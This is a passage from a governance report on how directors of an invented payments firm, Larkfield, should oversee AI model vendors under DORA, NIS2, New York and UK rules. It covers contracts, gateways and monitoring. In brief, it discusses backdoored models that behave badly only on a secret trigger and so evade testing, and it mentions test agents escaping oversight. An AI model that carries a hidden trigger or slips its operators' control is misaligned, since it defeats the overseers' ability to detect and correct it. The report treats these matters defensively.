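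In January 2026, the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2, mainly to simplify compliance, and a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk technology suppliers in critical industries. Neither proposal can become law until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it. The supplier rules are aimed at the risk that a hostile government might control a supplier, rather than the risk that it might attack one, which is the concern with American model vendors.

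### DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms in the EU since January 2025. As a regulation, it binds them directly. *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, an official EUR-Lex summary, says it covers firms such as banks, insurers and investment firms. DORA also covers payment institutions such as Larkfield's Irish subsidiary.

Under Article 4 of NIS2, the directive's rules on supervision and enforcement, and any parts matched by a law for one sector, do not apply where that law requires cybersecurity measures at least equivalent to those in NIS2. DORA is such a law, so a bank's directors look to it for their duties, and NIS2's ban on chief executives does not apply to them. Larkfield's subsidiary is probably outside NIS2 in any case, because the directive's financial categories are banks and market infrastructure such as stock exchanges.

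Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *DORA Management Body Requirements*, a guide from a compliance software company, counts nine duties that Article 5 places on the management body. The ones that matter most for an AI vendor require the directors to:

- take ultimate responsibility for the firm's ICT risk (ICT is information and communication technology);
- decide how much of that risk the firm will tolerate;
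- approve the policy on using outside ICT suppliers, and review it periodically;
- approve and review the plans for keeping the business running and recovering after an incident;
- set up reporting channels that tell them about supplier arrangements, planned material changes to these, and the possible effect on critical functions.

Directors must also keep their knowledge up to date through regular training.

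The reporting duty resembles Delaware's duty of oversight but is much more precise, since Delaware's courts largely let directors decide what a reporting system contains. Under Article 5, if Larkfield's Irish subsidiary planned to let an AI agent issue refunds without human approval, its directors should probably hear about it beforehand.

DORA's *Article 28 General principles* (European Union, 2022) requires a firm that buys ICT services to "remain fully responsible" for its own legal obligations. Before signing a contract, the firm must assess the risks, including depending too heavily on one supplier. Its management body must regularly review the risks of contracts that support critical or important functions. DORA also regulates the terms of those contracts and requires plans for leaving the supplier.

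Under DORA, financial firms may use only suppliers that meet "appropriate information security standards", and for critical or important functions they must consider whether the supplier uses the best and most current standards. DORA does not mention RAND's scale, so it is unclear whether a vendor at or just below SL3 would qualify. A regulator seems unlikely to insist on SL4, which might shut financial firms out of every leading model if Anthropic is right that no leading developer can yet withstand sophisticated state hackers. But a regulator might still object if a firm relied on a vendor for a critical function and held only an ordinary security certificate as evidence of the vendor's security.

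Few-Wiegratz notes that national authorities can penalise individual members of the management body who are responsible for a breach, subject to conditions in national law. DORA lets member states set the size of fines for financial firms.

### Whether a model vendor is a critical supplier

DORA uses "critical" in two ways. A financial firm decides which of its functions are critical or important, and that decision determines how closely its board must watch the suppliers that support those functions. EU authorities separately designate certain suppliers as critical to the whole financial sector and oversee those suppliers themselves.

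A model vendor is almost certainly an ICT third-party provider under DORA. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company providing services such as cloud computing, software or data analytics qualifies. A financial firm's duties under Article 28 therefore apply whether or not the EU has designated the vendor as critical.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical technology providers on 18 November 2025. They began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list has 19 providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. OpenAI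 and Anthropic were not on it. The authorities update the list yearly, so a board should have management check the current version.

The first list therefore covered the largest companies that host frontier models but left out two of the best-known companies that make them. Some other providers that arguably met the criteria were also missing, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). The law firm suggests that the authorities might examine fourth parties by checking how designated providers manage their subcontractors. Supervisors might look at Anthropic this way if Larkfield's subsidiary used Claude through Amazon, but not if it bought access from Anthropic directly. Designation does not certify that a provider is secure or relieve the customer of any duty.

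Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in September 2026. That law deals with online services' effects on their users and the public. The designation does not make OpenAI a critical supplier under DORA, though directors who see it in a headline could think it does.

### New York's financial regulation

New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) licenses banks, insurers and many other financial companies. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires the board or an equivalent body to oversee cyber risk. In an October 2025 letter to these companies, *Guidance on Managing Risks Related to Third Party Service Providers*, NYDFS explained that the regulation requires directors to understand cyber risk well enough to offer a "credible challenge" to management's decisions. If management proposed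 giving an AI agent access to every payment record, for example, a director should be able to ask why and recognise a weak answer.

Part 500 also requires the board or a senior officer to approve the company's cybersecurity policies every year. NIS2 and DORA are stricter on this point because the management body itself must give its approval.

Part 500, the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulation, requires companies to have written policies on suppliers, check suppliers before signing, set contract requirements and reassess suppliers periodically. The department states in its guidance letter that it is adding no new requirements, according to Inside Privacy's *NYDFS publishes industry guidance on managing cyber risks*. The letter may still change what companies do, because it previews how the department's examiners will assess their oversight of suppliers, as Sidley's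 *New York Department of Financial Services NYDFS clarifies expectations* (2025) points out. The department can penalise a company that breaks Part 500, but the regulation has no separate penalty for directors.

### The UK code and the UK bill

The UK government published its Cyber Governance Code of Practice in April 2025 for the boards of medium-sized and large organisations. A board that follows the code decides how much cyber risk the organisation will accept, takes training, and receives formal reports at least every quarter. The board also seeks assurance that staff routinely assess suppliers and that the organisation could withstand an attack through one of them.

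The code is voluntary and carries no penalty, but a court could use it in a negligence case as evidence of what a reasonably diligent UK director would have done.

Companies listed in London may also have to consider cyber controls under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code. The board should declare whether the company's most important controls are effective, or the company must explain why it has not done so. The Financial Reporting Council, which writes the code, has confirmed that the declaration does not require boards to guarantee cyber security, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

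The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would go further than either code. Ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025 to extend the UK's rules for essential services to more organisations, including many data centres and IT service companies. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* explains that regulators could also designate a company as a "critical supplier" if an incident disrupting its services would probably significantly affect the economy or society. A model vendor might qualify if, for example, hospitals came to depend on it.

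In September 2026, members of the House of Lords debated whether the UK's cybersecurity bill should make executives personally liable. Baronesses Kidron and Ludford backed amendments that would do so. The government defended the existing fines on companies, of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of turnover, and promised later regulations on board-level governance, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. The board's exact duties will depend on those regulations, which do not yet exist.

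The Lords later added a clause on AI agents to the bill. By late November 2026, MPs had debated the amended bill, but it was not yet law. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC, the clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. The clause fits the escape of OpenAI's test agents better than a foreign state's break-in at a vendor.

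### The NACD-ISA handbook

American directors have a voluntary guide in the *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight*, from the National Association of Corporate Directors and the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group. The fifth edition, from 2026, has a set of questions about suppliers. Lovejoy (2026), in *Board Oversight of Third-Party & Supply Chain Cyber Risk*, suggests that directors ask management, among other things:

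- which executive is responsible for supplier risk across the company;
- whether the company ranks vendors by how critical their service is and what data they can access, and not just by the size of the contract;
- whether management can identify the most critical dependencies, including key fourth parties;
- how the company manages risks from open-source software and AI components;
- whether it can enforce the security standards in its contracts, and whether its insurance would cover an incident at a supplier;
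- whether it has rehearsed the failure of a critical supplier.

The question about ranking is especially useful for AI. Larkfield might spend less on its model vendor than on office rent, yet the vendor receives the payment histories of Larkfield's customers. Asking about fourth parties could reveal a model inside a help-desk product that nobody had listed as AI.

Lovejoy also describes the 2024 attacks on customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company. Criminals used stolen credentials to enter hundreds of customers' accounts that lacked multifactor authentication, without breaching Snowflake's platform. A board that asked only about Snowflake's security would have missed its own company's lack of multifactor authentication.

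The questions do not cover which attackers a vendor can withstand, so a board worried about foreign states would have to add that question. US disclosure rules require companies to report on their boards' governance of supplier risk, so Lovejoy is imprecise in writing that the rules require boards to report on it. The handbook creates no duty, so a Delaware director breaks no law by ignoring it.

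### The AI Act's duties on deploying companies

The EU's AI Act also places duties on companies that deploy AI, but these mainly concern how its use affects people. Article 26 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A company that uses one must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

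These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

Larkfield's support and coding agents are probably not high-risk under the AI Act, and Article 26 of the Act gives the board no specific task. A company could meet all of its duties under the article and still have no plan for a state attack on its vendor. A management report to the board on AI Act compliance therefore does not replace the report on supplier risk that DORA requires.

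### Larkfield's two boards

Suppose Larkfield's Delaware parent signs the contract with the AI vendor and lets its Irish subsidiary use the support agent. Suppose also that the parent works through a partner bank and holds no licence from New York's financial regulator. The two boards then have different duties, even though both companies depend on the same model.

| Source of duty | Directors of the Irish subsidiary | Directors of the Delaware parent |
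|---|---|---|
| DORA | Express duties to approve the supplier policy, set up reporting and take training | None directly |
| NIS2 | Probably none, because payment institutions fall outside its financial categories | None |
| New York's Part 500 | None | None without a licence; a stock-market listing does not count as one |
| UK code and NACD-ISA handbook | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| General company law | Reasonable care | A good-faith effort to oversee the company |

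In January the parent's board reviews the vendor and accepts the risk. The Irish directors cannot simply adopt that decision, because their company remains responsible for its own compliance. They need to decide whether answering customers' questions about payments is a critical or important function. If it is, they must regularly review the risks of the arrangement, which requires reports on their own company's use of the agent.

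In practice the Irish board may have little control, since the contract, the engineers and the credentials are all in the United States. It can still refuse to use the agent, or to let it read Irish customers' full payment histories. If the directors never consider the question, the Central Bank of Ireland could act against the subsidiary and, within the limits of Irish law, against individual directors. DORA does not require bad faith for those penalties.

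DORA can also affect the parent's directors indirectly. If the directors learn from managers that the subsidiary is breaking DORA and let it continue to save money, a shareholder could accuse them of knowingly allowing a breach of the law.

### Accountability and paperwork

The legal argument for naming the board follows from the SolarWinds ruling, because a rule like DORA turns what would otherwise be a business decision into a legal obligation. The economic argument is that much of the harm from a data breach falls on customers, so a board that considers only its own company's losses may spend too little on prevention.

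Express duties might also help bad news, like the FDA's letters to Teligent, reach directors. Article 5 of DORA requires directors to set up the channel for reporting major incidents to them, so they cannot leave managers to decide whether to mention one. In the Lords debate, Kidron and Ludford argued more broadly that changing the culture of cybersecurity has to start at the top.

The main objection to a duty to approve something is that directors can meet it just by signing. Directors who fear a penalty want documents showing that they acted, and the easiest documents to get from a frontier vendor are ordinary certificates, which are weak evidence of protection against state attackers. Miller complains that most businesses still check their suppliers once a year with a questionnaire. NCC Group, a security company, has questioned whether the UK bill's requirements will "translate into measurable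 improvements", according to ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*. Assigning cybersecurity to committees did not keep SolarWinds' full board informed.

This objection is strongest against duties to approve a policy. Larkfield's Irish directors could approve a 40-page supplier policy that never mentions the AI vendor. A duty to hear about material changes is harder to meet just by signing a document, because someone has to write down what is changing and what could go wrong before the support agent is allowed to issue refunds.

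## Supply-chain controls the board should require

Before an agent can issue refunds, someone at the company has to propose it, choose a supplier, sign a contract and connect the agent to the payment system. The board can set conditions at each step. DORA makes some of these conditions legal duties for Larkfield's Irish subsidiary, but for the Delaware parent they are mostly guidance and good practice. The directors decide which controls must exist before a model gets access to anything valuable, and they ask management for evidence that those controls are in place.

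### Finding every use of the model

Directors can't judge a proposal for another AI agent unless they know what the company already runs on the same vendor's models. They should require a list of every use of those models, including in software the company has bought.

No single method finds every AI model Larkfield uses. Purchase records don't show an employee's free account. Network logs might, but they don't show a model used in a help-desk product if the supplier calls it from its own machines. To find those models, Larkfield has to ask each software supplier which models it uses and who hosts them.

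Even the largest suppliers may rely on another company's model. *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* (Kostakis Bouzoukas, CLS Blue Sky Blog, February 2026) cites a joint statement by Apple and Google describing a collaboration in which Apple would base its next AI models on Google's. A company that gives its staff iPhones might therefore depend on a model derived from Google's without having bought any AI from Google.

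Many organisations seem to have incomplete records of their AI supply chains. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by a British innovation company and an Oxford University cyber security centre, reports that 78 per cent of workshop participants said their organisations had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, so the percentage is a rough guide at best. Some participants worked in cybersecurity and defence, where records might be better than at a typical company.

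Larkfield's Irish subsidiary can start with the register that DORA requires. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a financial firm must record all its contracts for technology services and distinguish those that support critical or important functions. It must also tell its regulator in good time when it plans a contract for such a function. The register can miss an employee's personal account, so the subsidiary also needs the wider search.

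For each use, the list should name the vendor, the host, the data the model receives, the systems it can reach, the actions it can take and the manager responsible.

### Ranking uses by the damage a compromised model could do

A simple way to rank a use is to suppose that an attacker can read everything the company sends to the model and can choose everything the model sends back. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggest something similar for models used in cyber defence, which they would rank by the harm a compromise could cause. The test works equally well for Larkfield's other uses:

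| Use | If an attacker reads what Larkfield sends | If an attacker chooses the answers | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Source code and its weaknesses | A hidden flaw in the software that moves money | High |
| Support agent | Customers' payment histories | False advice, fraudulent refunds if it can issue them | High |
| Meeting notetaker used by executives | Unannounced results and plans | Misleading minutes, which those present might correct | Medium |
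| Contract-review tool | Confidential terms agreed with merchants | A missed clause, which a lawyer might catch | Medium |
| Marketing assistant | Mostly text meant for publication | Embarrassing copy, which an editor should catch | Low |

The notetaker is probably the cheapest item in the table, so a ranking by contract size would have put it last. It is probably also the item most likely to have had no security review.

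A use should move up the ranking when it gains a new permission. The support agent becomes more dangerous once it can issue refunds, even if the vendor, model and price stay the same. An annual review could miss the change for eleven months, so management should reassess the use's rank before granting the permission.

The board also needs to see how many high-ranking uses depend on one vendor. Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, DORA requires a financial firm to ask whether it could easily replace the supplier, whether it already has several such contracts with the same or closely connected suppliers, and whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the service. Both of Larkfield's agents use the same vendor. If the help-desk product does too, one attack on that vendor could interrupt all three.

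### Choosing where the model runs

Larkfield can buy the model from its vendor, buy the same model through a cloud provider, or download a model's weights and run them on its own machines. The last choice usually means accepting a different model, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer the weights of their leading models for download. Each arrangement changes the routes an attacker could use:

| Route of attack | Vendor's own service | Same model through a cloud provider | Downloaded weights run in-house |
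|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Little direct harm to the customer | Little direct harm, though more companies hold the weights | No secret to steal, unless the company has trained the model on its own data |
| Tampering | Open before and after release | Open before delivery; an intruder at the vendor may not reach the host's copy | Open before publication; afterwards the company can check that the file has not changed |
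| Theft of data and keys | The vendor's machines hold the requests | The host's machines hold them, and sometimes the vendor's too | Closed at the vendor; depends on the company's own defences |
| Shared software and repositories | Open through the software that connects to the model | Open in the same way | Wider, because the weights and the programs that run them come from outside |
| Loss of service | An outage at the vendor stops the work | An outage at the host stops it | No vendor can switch it off, but the company's own machines can fail |

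The cloud provider's version of the model may suit Larkfield if the provider already stores Larkfield's payment database, because requests would then go to a company that holds the same records. Some hosted services pass requests on to the model's vendor, so Larkfield should get written confirmation of whether this one does before relying on that advantage. Larkfield would also depend more heavily on one host.

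Running a model in-house gives a company the most control, but it is not automatically the safest choice. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an industry project, warns against assuming that internally stored models are secure. An insider with storage access could alter a model and leave few traces. Weight files in some formats can also contain hidden code that runs when they are loaded, and the Coalition recommends using only formats that prevent this. The supporting software is also a risk. Plexal and GCSCC describe how attackers in 2022 uploaded a fake component of PyTorch, a widely used package for building and running models, and it stole data from users' machines.

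The choice between hosting a model in-house and using a vendor depends partly on whom an attacker would target. A frontier vendor probably has better defences than a payments company like Larkfield, but it also holds thousands of customers' data, so attackers would put much more effort into breaching it. Larkfield's own servers would be easier to break into but a less attractive target. Running a model itself would help if Larkfield mainly fears being one of many victims of a break-in at the vendor, but it could make theft easier if a state wanted Larkfield's records in particular.

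### Asking the vendor for evidence

Once management has chosen a supplier, it should ask for evidence about the systems that would handle Larkfield's requests, in addition to what the vendor publishes. The Coalition for Secure AI lists what a customer of a hosted model should request:

- cryptographic proof that the machines run the configuration the vendor has declared, known as attestation;
- reports from scans for known flaws in the supporting software;
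- evidence that the vendor controls and monitors access to its infrastructure;
- a signed record of the model's path from development to use;
- independent security assessments.

It also suggests asking how the vendor separates one customer's data from another's, since many customers usually share the same machines.

A vendor might readily share a summary of an independent assessment, but it is much less likely to share a full record of how it trained the model. Megas and colleagues say customers should ensure that a supplier's training methods and data are accessible and transparent. Frontier vendors treat much of this information as a trade secret, so Larkfield would have to give up the leading models if it insisted on access.

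Management should show the board what it asked the vendor for, what it received and what the vendor refused. Each important refusal should lead to a limit on the model's use. For example, if the vendor won't explain how it separates customers' data, Larkfield can send it less data.

### What a bill of materials can and cannot show

A software bill of materials is a formal list of the components in a program and where they came from. A version for AI adds the model, its training data and the other parts of the system. Megas and colleagues recommend these lists to make AI components more transparent.

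The lists are useful when someone corrupts a shared component. During the LiteLLM attack, a company with an up-to-date list could have searched it for the package and found the affected programs in minutes, instead of having to ask every engineering team.

A vendor's component list reveals much less about a hosted model than about a downloaded one. A customer who downloads the weights can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with the one the developer published. With a hosted model, the customer has no file to check, so the list could be accurate while an altered model answers the customer's requests. Attestation could narrow this gap if the vendor offered it.

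A bill of materials also can't reveal a backdoor in the model it lists. A poisoned model and a clean one could have the same architecture, the same software and the same entry for "public web text". Customers can't use the list to find out which employees can read their requests, or whether an intruder is already in the system. Larkfield should ask for the list, but its directors shouldn't treat it as evidence that the model is safe.

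### What the contract should contain

The law sets much of the contract for Larkfield's Irish subsidiary. *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022), part of the European Union's DORA, lists the terms a financial firm needs in its technology contracts. Some terms apply to every such contract, and stricter ones apply where the service supports a critical or important function. What the contract must contain therefore depends partly on whether the Irish directors think the support agent serves such a function.

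The list covers technology services in general, so it leaves gaps for a hosted model:

| Subject | What Article 30 requires | What Larkfield should add |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Help with an incident, free or at a price set in advance; for critical or important functions, notice of developments that could materially affect the service | Notice within 24 hours of an intrusion into systems that hold its requests or keys, even if the service still works |
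| Model changes | Updates to the description of service levels, but nothing specific about models | Advance notice, a definition of an emergency change, and a right to stay on a version for a stated time |
| Logs | Nothing specific | Records of its own requests and of the vendor's access to them, kept for a stated time |
| Audit | For critical or important functions, unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, with other forms of assurance if an audit would affect other clients' rights | An audit scope that includes the machines serving the model |
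| Subcontractors | Whether the supplier may subcontract critical or important functions, and on what conditions; where it processes data, with notice before it moves | The names of all companies that can read the requests, and notice of new ones |
| Data retention | Confidentiality, and return of data when the contract ends or the supplier fails | A deletion deadline and a ban on training with Larkfield's data |

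The gap on incidents matters most for espionage. A spy could copy a month of Larkfield's requests while the vendor met every target for speed and availability, and the vendor might argue that the service was unaffected. EU data protection law separately requires a supplier to report a breach of personal data to its customer, but that duty does not cover the source code that the coding agent sends.

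Rules for model changes need an exception for emergencies. If the vendor discovers that an attacker has tampered with a model, Larkfield would not want the vendor to wait 30 days before replacing it. Bouzoukas suggests agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency, such as an outage, a security issue or a severe defect. For other changes, the customer would have time to test the new version, and a named person would approve it before it reached users.

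DORA also requires contracts for critical or important functions to make the supplier cooperate in threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists imitate real attackers, using intelligence about them. Such a test comes closer than an ordinary certificate to testing the service against an attack by a state. Regulators choose which firms must run these tests, partly by their importance to the financial system, so a small payments company may never have to run one.

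Larkfield's parent signs the contract and passes the service on to the Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary probably needs the same terms in its own agreement with the parent, with the vendor as the parent's subcontractor.

These terms give Larkfield information and perhaps compensation, but they don't stop an intruder. Software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay, and the promise of notice is useless if the vendor never detects the attack.

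### When the vendor will not negotiate

A small customer may be unable to get such terms. A frontier vendor has thousands of business customers and no reason to write a separate contract for each. It also has good reason to refuse some requests, because letting every customer's auditors into its data centres would give spies more chances to enter.

However, Larkfield may not need to negotiate its own contract. A vendor that wants European banks as customers has to offer them terms that satisfy Article 30, and Larkfield can ask for the same terms. If Larkfield buys through a cloud provider, its existing agreement may already cover part of the list. Standard terms are weaker if the vendor can change them without the customer's consent, so Larkfield's lawyers should check early for a clause that allows this.

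Customers can also share an audit by appointing one auditor to examine the vendor for all of them. *Article 8 Contractual clauses*, part of the European Union's DORA technical standard, requires a firm's policy to provide for pooled audits and pooled testing where appropriate. Brundage and colleagues put the minimum cost of their second level of audit at $1 million, so 50 customers sharing that cost equally would pay $20,000 each. The vendor still has to agree to the audit, and each firm remains responsible for judging whether the results cover its own use.

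Regulation strengthens a small customer's position because its larger competitors have to ask for the same terms. But DORA places the duty on the financial firm, so the firm may have to do without the service if the vendor refuses. Bird & Bird's *DORA*, a law firm's guide for in-house lawyers, argues that a firm can use proportionality to decide whether a contract needs every relevant term in Article 30. This argument would help with low-risk uses, but it is risky for the support agent because Article 30 says that contracts "shall include at least" the listed terms.

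Threatening to change vendors might also work. In the Plexal and GCSCC survey, about five of the 18 respondents (28 per cent) said their organisations had changed vendors over trust or compliance. But if every leading vendor is vulnerable to attack by states, changing vendors might improve the contract more than the security.

The objection is strongest against individual audit rights and weakest against limiting use, because a company can send a vendor less data without anyone's permission.

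### Limits on the company's own side

These controls are the most valuable because they still work after a state has broken into the vendor. Many of them are possible because an agent's model can't use tools directly. To read Larkfield's database, the model writes a request, such as one for a single customer's recent payments, and a program carries it out. If that program, called a gateway, runs on Larkfield's machines, Larkfield can check every request before acting on it. The gateway can also hold the database key, so the vendor never needs it.

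Suppose the support agent answers 4,000 enquiries a day and the gateway allows 5,000 lookups a day. An intruder who controlled the model could still make it request records, which would go to the vendor's machines. But copying all two million customers' records would take 400 days, whereas with no limits it might take one night. If the gateway also refused requests about customers with no open enquiry, the intruder could reach only a small part of the database.

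Each agent should have its own keys, with only the permissions it needs. Larkfield could then cancel the support agent's key without stopping the engineers' work, and someone who stole the coding agent's key could not read payments.

Sending the agent less data limits what an intruder can read and requires no change to the model. If the average customer has made 300 payments and the agent receives the last ten, each request exposes about 3 per cent of the history. Some customers will ask about older payments, so staff need a way to release more.

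A person should approve any action that the company can't easily reverse, such as sending money or changing the software that sends it. If Larkfield issues 400 refunds a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes three hours and 20 minutes a day. That is a modest workload, but 30 seconds may not be enough to notice a clever fraud. Requiring approval for harmless actions too would make fraud even harder to notice, since reviewers who see thousands of routine requests tend to stop reading them.

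Larkfield should pin the model version for both agents, so that it can test each new version before switching and return to the old one if the new one behaves badly. However, vendors eventually retire old models, and pinning a version does not prove that the vendor is running it.

The company should also check digital signatures on the software and weights it downloads. A signature identifies who published a file and reveals any later change. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model's signature before deployment and again while it runs. The check would catch a file altered in storage, but it would miss a backdoor the developer unknowingly signed or a malicious file signed with a stolen key.

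These controls let the board focus on how much Larkfield would lose if the vendor couldn't resist a foreign intelligence service. Larkfield's own engineers can estimate that loss, whereas the board has no way to determine whether the vendor could resist. The controls don't protect the data that Larkfield still sends, and a reviewer could still miss a subtle flaw in the coding agent's work.

### How the published guidance differs

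Larkfield doesn't have to invent its list of controls, but no published document provides all of it.

| Document | Status | What it offers | Weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-161 | Final guidance, voluntary for private companies | A general method for managing supplier risk | Not specific to AI models |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Draft, voluntary | Security outcomes with priorities | Few instructions for hosted models |
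| NIST's control overlays | Early development | Planned controls for assistants and agents | The useful parts are not ready |
| Coalition for Secure AI guide | Published June 2025, voluntary | Threats, countermeasures and evidence to request | Assumes cooperative vendors |
| Bouzoukas's checklist | One author's proposal | One page that directors can use | No limits on agents' permissions |

SP 800-161 covers the policies, plans and risk assessments a company needs for anything it buys. The draft Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It gives two of its first nine supply-chain outcomes top priority for securing AI systems: making supplier risk part of the company's overall risk management, and monitoring each supplier's risk throughout the relationship. The Profile states that standard cybersecurity practices apply to six of the nine.

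Bouzoukas disagrees with part of that view. He argues that ordinary supplier reviews assume the buyer controls when software changes and can reproduce a failure on its own machines, and that both assumptions may be false for a hosted model. Larkfield can reconcile the two positions by ranking and assessing a model vendor in the usual way, then adding more protection on its own side because it will have less evidence than usual.

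NIST held a working session (NIST, 2026) on 28 April 2026 to discuss changes for the next draft of the Profile. It has since renamed the document the Cyber SI Profile, after the administration's new term for AI.

The overlays may eventually be more practical. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned uses. When NIST last updated the page, on 20 October 2026, it offered only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast or classify. That outline (NIST, 2026) also places predictive AI before generative AI, which Larkfield uses, in the planned order of publication, so the board should not wait for the generative AI overlay.

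Bouzoukas's checklist is the easiest for directors to use. It fits on one page and asks management to state:

- where the model runs, what systems it touches, and what data the vendor receives and keeps;
- how the vendor announces changes, who tests them, and what would make the company freeze or reverse one;
- which logs the company can see, how it would investigate a failure independently, and whom it would call;
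- how the company would continue if the vendor became unavailable.

He adds that within one business day of a significant change or incident at the vendor, management should be able to say, with evidence, what changed, who was affected and which controls worked or failed. If it can't, he would treat the product as not ready to launch.

A state's intrusion would make that deadline very hard to meet, because the vendor may not know within a day what the attacker took. Larkfield should still be able to establish from its own logs which customers' records it had sent, which keys the vendor held and what the agents had done that week. Management can rehearse this before launch with an invented incident, and the directors can ask to see the results. The checklist has no question about which attackers the vendor can withstand and sets no limits on an agent's actions, so Larkfield would have to add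 both.

### Two pages of controls for Larkfield

The board's paper for the two agents could fit on two pages, one for each. The numbers are illustrative.

Page one covers the support agent:

| Subject | The board decides | Management does |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | The agent receives only what it needs to answer the enquiry | Sends the last ten transactions without card numbers; staff can release more |
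| Database access | No outside company holds a key to the payment database | Keeps the key in Larkfield's gateway; allows lookups only for open enquiries, up to 5,000 a day |
| Money | The agent never sends money without a person's approval | Trains the approvers and checks a sample of their decisions each month |
| Contract | No launch without incident notice and a deletion deadline | Seeks notice within 24 hours and deletion within 30 days; reports any refusal |
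| Model changes | No untested version answers customers, except in an emergency | Pins the version and runs 200 test enquiries before moving |
| Interruption | Customers can always reach a person | Keeps enough trained staff and rehearses a day without the agent |

Page two covers the coding agent:

| Subject | The board decides | Management does |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the agent may work on software that moves money | Gives its key access only to the approved code |
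| Responsibility | A named engineer answers for every change | Requires two reviewers for payment software; prevents the agent from approving its own work |
| Live systems | The agent cannot reach customer records or release software | Runs it on a separate machine and blocks unfamiliar internet addresses |
| Secrets | The vendor receives no working passwords or keys | Removes them from the code before the agent can read it |
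| Outside components | Larkfield accepts a short delay in routine updates | Locks versions, checks signatures and waits three days, except for urgent security fixes |
| Records | Larkfield can reconstruct what the agent did | Stores logs where neither the agent nor the vendor can change them |

The hardest decision for the board is whether to let the coding agent work on payment software. Allowing it would save the most engineering time but expose Larkfield to the sabotage that reviewers are least likely to catch. A cautious board might keep the agent out of that code for the first six months and meanwhile measure how many of its ordinary mistakes the reviewers miss.

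Management should be able to tighten any of these limits on its own, but it should return to the board before loosening one. If the head of support later wants the agent to issue refunds under $20 by itself, the proposal should include the most a compromised agent could pay out in a day. With a limit of 400 such refunds a day, that would be just under $8,000, and the directors might reasonably agree.

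## Monitoring, board reports and escalation

If the support agent starts issuing small refunds, the daily limit caps one day's fraud at just under $8,000, but a month of unnoticed fraud could still cost nearly $240,000. Someone has to spot the first signs, understand them and, if they are serious, tell the directors. Delaware's duty of oversight and DORA both call for a reporting system, but they leave most of its design to the company.

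### Where a warning can come from

A notice from the vendor is usually the most informative warning, because only the vendor can see inside its own machines. But the vendor can't warn of an intruder it hasn't found, and vendors sometimes miss even their own mistakes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. Nobody was trying to hide these faults, which at their peak affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. Larkfield may also miss a notice if the vendor sends it to the engineer who opened the account and that engineer has since left. It may then learn of a breach from the news.

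Government advisories describe attackers' tools and methods, as the FBI's alert on Artex did. They may appear before a vendor knows it is a target, but a company can rarely learn from them whether it is a victim. Some governments also send alerts directly to companies. British companies, for example, can sign up for the National Cyber Security Centre's Early Warning service, according to *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* (2026), an article on a business advice site.

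Records of how programs use Larkfield's access keys can show that someone has stolen a key. If the vendor bills Larkfield for 6,000 requests on a day when Larkfield's gateway sent 4,000, someone else probably made the other 2,000. The records would look normal if a spy at the vendor were reading Larkfield's genuine requests.

Logs of the agents' actions and outgoing connections can show a strange download or a lookup of a customer who never wrote in, but not a subtle flaw in the code.

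### The arithmetic of repeated tests

Larkfield's staff can also test the model by sending it invented enquiries and checking the answers. Suppose an altered model misbehaves on a share p of prompts. One test misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one test detects it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of prompts on which the model misbehaves | 200 tests | 300 tests | 3,000 tests |
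|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 26% | 95% |
| 0% (it misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula is valid only if the tests are independent and the checker detects bad answers. Three hundred rewordings of one question about a late refund provide far less evidence than 300 independent tests.

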